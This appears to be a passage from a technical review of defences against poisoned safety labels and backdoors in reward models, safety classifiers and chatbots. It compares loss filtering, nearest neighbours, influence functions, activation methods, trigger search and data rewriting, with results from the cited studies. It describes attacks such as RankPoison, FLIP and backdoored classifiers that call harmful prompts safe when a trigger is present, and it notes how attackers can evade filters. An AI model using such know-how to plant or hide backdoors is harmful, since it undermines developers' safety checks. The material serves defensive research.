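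Wang and colleagues tested anomaly filtering against RankPoison, their attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer. They removed the 5% of preference pairs with the highest training loss, the same share that the attack had corrupted. The average answer fell from 86 tokens to 77, compared with 63 for a clean chatbot, so the filter removed about 40% of the added length. But the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also discarded uncorrupted labels about harm. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer returned to its clean level, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the filter had worked.

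RankPoison tends to select pairs whose two answers get similar scores, so reversing their labels adds little loss. Even the clean reward model's rankings differed from 30% of the honest test labels, so many honest pairs probably had a higher loss than the corrupted ones.

A model can learn the false labels it trains on, which lowers their loss, so it is better to measure loss on examples left out of training. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found that ranking left-out examples by loss worked better than more complicated methods. They also found that human errors were harder to detect than artificial ones.

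Confident learning uses the same left-out predictions but sets a separate cutoff for each label. The cutoff for "unsafe" is the model's average confidence in "unsafe" across the examples that annotators labelled unsafe. The method flags a "safe" example if the model's confidence that it is unsafe exceeds this cutoff. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). People checked the flagged labels and found that 51% were wrong.

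Leaving examples out may not expose a backdoor. Suppose a developer splits a dataset with 32 poisoned examples into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. Each model still trains on about 29 of the 32. If those are enough for it to learn the backdoor, it will give the remaining three the same false labels. Leaving out all the labels from one annotator or one delivery at a time would work better, if the false labels share a source and the developer has recorded it.

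### Nearest neighbours

A second approach compares each label with the labels of examples that have similar features. If a request is labelled "safe" but 18 of the 20 requests with the closest features are labelled "unsafe", the label is suspicious.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on 50,000 small photographs, with 1,500 labels flipped by FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random corrupted example looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

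The choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. When the attack aimed to make the classifier mistake dogs for cats, the neighbour test had an AUC of 0.546 using the poisoned classifier's own features. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels. Training on the false labels had moved the flipped images closer to their false class, which made them hard to detect. For safety labels, this suggests taking features from a language model that wasn't trained on the suspect data.

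Dey and Islam then used each method to delete the same number of images, about 6% of the dataset, and retrained the classifier. The last method in the table compares each image with the average features of every class.

| Method, with DINOv2 features | AUC, dogs as cats | Attack success, trucks as deer | Attack success, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 8.6% | 53.6% |
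| Confident learning | 0.959 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.2% | 25.7% |

On the dogs and cats data, the method with the lowest AUC gave the best protection. This can happen because AUC depends on the whole ranking, while a filter deletes only the top-ranked examples. A developer should therefore judge a filter by retraining the model on the filtered data. Even then, an attacker who knows the filter can reverse the result. When the attacker chose label flips that the class-average method would miss, that method found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%.

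The attack was harder to remove where the classes overlap. Before running any attacks, Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the false label without contradicting the labels of most of their neighbours. No truck could pass as a deer this way, but 265 dogs could pass as cats. Legitimate and dangerous questions about the same pathogen are probably more like dogs and cats than trucks and deer.

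### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used one to find biased preference labels. Their method needs a trusted reference set, and it scores each preference pair i by

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the reference set, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves. A positive score means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the reference set. In a model with a single weight, suppose H is 2, ∇L is −0.5 and ∇ℓᵢ is 0.8. Training on the pair lowers the weight, which increases the loss on the reference set, so the score is positive, at 0.2, and the pair is suspect.

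Min and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence functions detected the length flips with an AUC of 0.80 and the sycophancy flips with an AUC of 0.71, while nearest neighbours and measures of the model's confidence reached only about 0.6. At the same false-positive rate, influence functions also caught more flips than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to judge the pairs.

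The team then applied the method to the original labels, without adding any flips, and had people check the 100 most suspicious.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found more than three times as many errors as random checking. But a developer who reversed all 100 flagged labels without reviewing them would have corrected 47 errors and introduced 38 new ones.

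The computing time is manageable. For 100,000 pairs, preparing the gradients took 11 hours and calculating the scores took about a minute and a half. As few as 50 reference pairs were enough, but they had to suit the task. With pairs from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.62. The reference sets also used examples, such as good answers that were short, to target a bias the team already knew about. As with Baracaldo's source filter, finding a backdoor this way would probably require reference examples that contain the trigger.

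### Internal activations

Activation methods look for examples that a trained model processes unusually. For instance, activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their activations and treats the smaller group as suspect.

Dey and Islam compared three such methods on FLIP. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the attack on trucks, these methods had to delete between 8,555 and 11,145 clean images, whereas the class-average method deleted 69. In the attack on dogs, two of the three never caught 90%, even after deleting half of every class. Better features from outside don't help, because these methods rely on the structure that the poisoned model has learned.

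The evidence on language models is also discouraging. Halloran and Bhatt (*Be Kind, Rewrite*, 2026) describe earlier work in which simple classifiers trained on activations could detect some backdoored models. They also describe a later study that found this detection depends heavily on the poisoning rate. Hughes and colleagues could not recover backdoors from directions in a model's activations, because the direction linked to the backdoor often differed from the one linked to the behaviour it produced. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates the difficulties using a chatbot poisoned during preference training. Its test compares 313 harmful prompts with 313 harmless ones of similar structure, but real traffic would be more varied.

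Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, may do better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that they make it much easier to identify the features behind unstable preferences, and its cases include reward models with backdoors. *SAFER* (2025) uses them on a safety reward model to choose which preference pairs to clean up. It also demonstrates that an attacker can use the same features to choose which pairs to corrupt.

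### Why honest boundary labels look suspicious

All four signs can also come from correct labels on difficult examples. Suppose a dangerous request reads like coursework, and a classifier gives it a 30% probability of being unsafe. The correct label, "unsafe", has a loss of 1.20. An attacker has labelled a second dangerous request "safe", and the classifier gives that request a 60% probability of being unsafe. The false label has a loss of 0.92, so a loss filter would discard the correct label first.

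The other methods have similar problems. A legitimate question about a toxin may have mostly dangerous questions as its neighbours. The only correct label on a rare danger may have a large influence because nothing else in the dataset covers that danger. Deleting such examples removes data the classifier needs to learn where the boundary lies.

Agreement filters are designed to remove difficult cases. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, takes labels from five language models and discards any item unless at least four agree. This suits a benchmark, which needs reliable answers, but a training set filtered this way would lose many of its boundary examples. Even on the remaining items, human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time.

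Automatic checkers are also least reliable on these cases. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) hand-labelled a tenth of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model correctly labelled 81% of harmful items but only 52% of those in the "acceptable" category, which depends heavily on context. A developer using this model to find errors would wrongly flag about half of the correct "acceptable" labels.

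### The odds of finding 32 labels among 33,000

In the largest training set that Bowers and colleagues poisoned, 32 of about 33,000 labels were false. The random 1% review described earlier has a 72.5% chance of missing them all. A 10% review would have only a 3% chance, but someone would have to check about 3,300 labels.

Suppose a detector finds all 32 false labels and wrongly flags just 1% of the clean examples. That 1% is about 330 examples, so only about 9% of the detector's flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one clean example in 1,000.

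This detector's usefulness depends on what the developer does with the flagged labels. Deleting them all would remove all the poison, along with 330 honest labels. If the dataset has 1,000 boundary examples and the honest labels all come from those, a third of them would be lost. Having people recheck the 362 flagged labels takes little more work than the random 1% review, and they would see all 32 poisoned examples instead of an average of 0.3.

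Real detectors can be far worse. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several on poisoned preference pairs for an image generator. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones. At those rates, a developer with 33,000 labels would have to check about 1,650 to find three of the 32 corrupted ones. Checking the same number at random would find one or two.

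In targeted relabelling, trusted people relabel the examples closest to the boundary without seeing the old labels, so the developer doesn't have to delete any examples. For example, a developer might have 2,000 such examples but only enough budget to relabel 330.

| Poisoned examples among the 2,000 | Average number relabelled | Chance of relabelling none |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.3 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 6% |
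| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row could easily apply to a backdoor, because its poisoned examples can be plainly harmful requests, far from the boundary. The developer should therefore also relabel examples whose labels clearly contradict the predictions of a model trained on other data. The suspect classifier's own scores are unreliable here, since it may have learned to rate the poisoned requests as safe.

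Relabelling corrects a false label even if nobody realises it was part of an attack. If annotators agree 76% of the time, as OpenAI's did, relabelling 330 honest examples would change about 80 labels, and five malicious ones would be hard to notice among them. Estimating each annotator's reliability could narrow the search if most of the false labels came from one person. Huang and colleagues addressed a different problem by screening seed examples for manipulated text before the pipeline had produced any labels.

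### Searching the trained model

A developer who buys or downloads a model may have no training data to inspect. ToxScreen, the July 2026 collection of backdoored models, tests what an auditor can do without that data. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean version of the model for comparison and does not know the trigger.

The token-by-token search described earlier worked well on some of the backdoored safety classifiers, which call harmful prompts safe when the trigger is present. The trigger made the classifiers based on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B call most harmful prompts safe, and no token had a comparable effect on the matching clean models. The search could not single out the trigger in the Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B classifiers. Across all the attack types, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top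 three in 17. Because the candidates always included the trigger, these figures measure only whether an auditor could recognise it after trying it.

Three more sophisticated methods, which use gradients to build a suspicious string piece by piece, never found the trigger. They found strings that worked as general jailbreaks instead.

Hughes and colleagues had more success telling triggers apart from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affected the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. Real triggers usually weakened that link much more than other strings did. When they kept only the candidates that reduced the measure by at least 20%, they removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. They defined the measure for refusals and for the sentiment of answers, so it's unclear how well it would work on a classifier's one-word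 verdicts.

Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced the average success of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, the damage to general ability was about as large as the benefit.

### Rewriting the training data

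Halloran and Bhatt propose cleaning every example before training, without trying to identify the bad ones. For each example, their method retrieves similar harmless examples from a trusted collection. A language model uses these as a guide to rewrite the original in a harmless form.

The experiments covered five backdoor attacks on four chatbots with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often, on average, prompts containing a trigger produced the harmful behaviour.

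| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Best defence applied during or after training | 49.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |

In a timed test, rewriting increased the total time for preparation, training and use by 38.5%. It didn't reduce the models' average scores on ordinary language tests. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding the harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't establish how much more likely.

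The method also helped against poisoning without a trigger. The team fine-tuned the chatbots on 5,000 examples, of which 2% were malicious. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of harmful requests before this training and 72% afterwards. With rewriting, it complied with 33%, which is much lower but still far above the original 2%.

This defence suits example answers for a chatbot better than safety labels. A safety classifier needs harmful requests in its training data. If the rewriting model made all of these requests harmless but kept their "unsafe" labels, the classifier would learn to block harmless requests. Rewriting both answers in a preference pair could also erase the difference that the label records. Halloran and Bhatt leave safety preference training to future work.

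Paraphrasing that kept the harmful meaning might suit a classifier better. If it removed the trigger from 32 poisoned requests, they would become ordinary mislabelled examples, which thousands of correct labels could outweigh. Paraphrasing probably wouldn't work against a trigger based on meaning, since a good paraphrase would preserve the trigger.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Developers can also leave the bad labels in place and use a loss designed to tolerate them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, describe a standard correction for random errors. If a share ε of preference labels is wrong, the corrected loss for each pair is

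[(1 − ε) × loss of the recorded label − ε × loss of the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 30%, the recorded label counts 1.75 times and the opposite label counts −0.75 times. If three of ten pairs on one topic are flipped at random, the true preference gets a total weight of 7 × 1.75 − 3 × 0.75 = 10 and the false one gets 3 × 1.75 − 7 × 0.75 = 0, so the correction removes the effect of the errors.

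Now suppose an attacker also flips 30% of the whole dataset, but reverses every pair on some topics and none on the others. On an attacked topic, all ten recorded labels are false. The false preference gets a weight of 17.5 and the true one gets −7.5, so the correction strengthens the attack. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make that assumption false.

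Another noise-tolerant loss gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. This has the same weakness as RankPoison's filter, because a high-loss pair may be difficult rather than corrupted. Once a model has fitted an attacker's labels, honest labels that contradict them can have the highest loss. *The Alignment Illusion* raises a related concern about regularisation, which limits how far training can move a model. Regularisation can weaken a planted preference, but the reward model may still rank the attacker's answer first, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that ranking.

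Yang and colleagues compared random and chosen flips using direct preference optimisation on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They flipped 48,000 labels (30%), which they call a severe stress test. A flip's impact depends only on how different the two answers' features are, so a developer can calculate it even when the labels are corrupted. One defence removes the 48,000 pairs with the highest potential impact, and the other gives them less weight. The table shows how far each model's preferences were from those of a model trained normally on clean data, where 0 means identical.

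| Labels flipped | No defence | High-impact pairs removed | High-impact pairs given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 30% at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 30% with the highest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

The same number of flips did almost four times as much damage when the attacker chose the pairs with the highest impact. Removing those pairs worked very well because the attacker and the defender had chosen exactly the same pairs. The first row shows how much harm removing them did when there was no attack.

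The defence was much weaker against the targeted attack from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper, which flips labels to push the model towards a particular goal. Removing high-impact pairs left the model's weights slightly further from the clean model's than no defence did. Combining removal with regularisation helped, but most of the benefit came from the regularisation. Regularisation alone gave a distance in preferences of 0.130, and also removing pairs reduced it to 0.118.

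Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any choice of flips, provided the developer doesn't underestimate how many there are. The proof covers models with fixed features and assumes that training stays within a bounded region. In tests on three datasets, the combined defences beat ordinary training when 20% to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defences could do more harm than the attack, and most of the attacks on safety labels described so far corrupt 10% or less. The defences could also remove valuable pairs, since a refusal and a detailed harmful answer to the same request are likely to have very different features.
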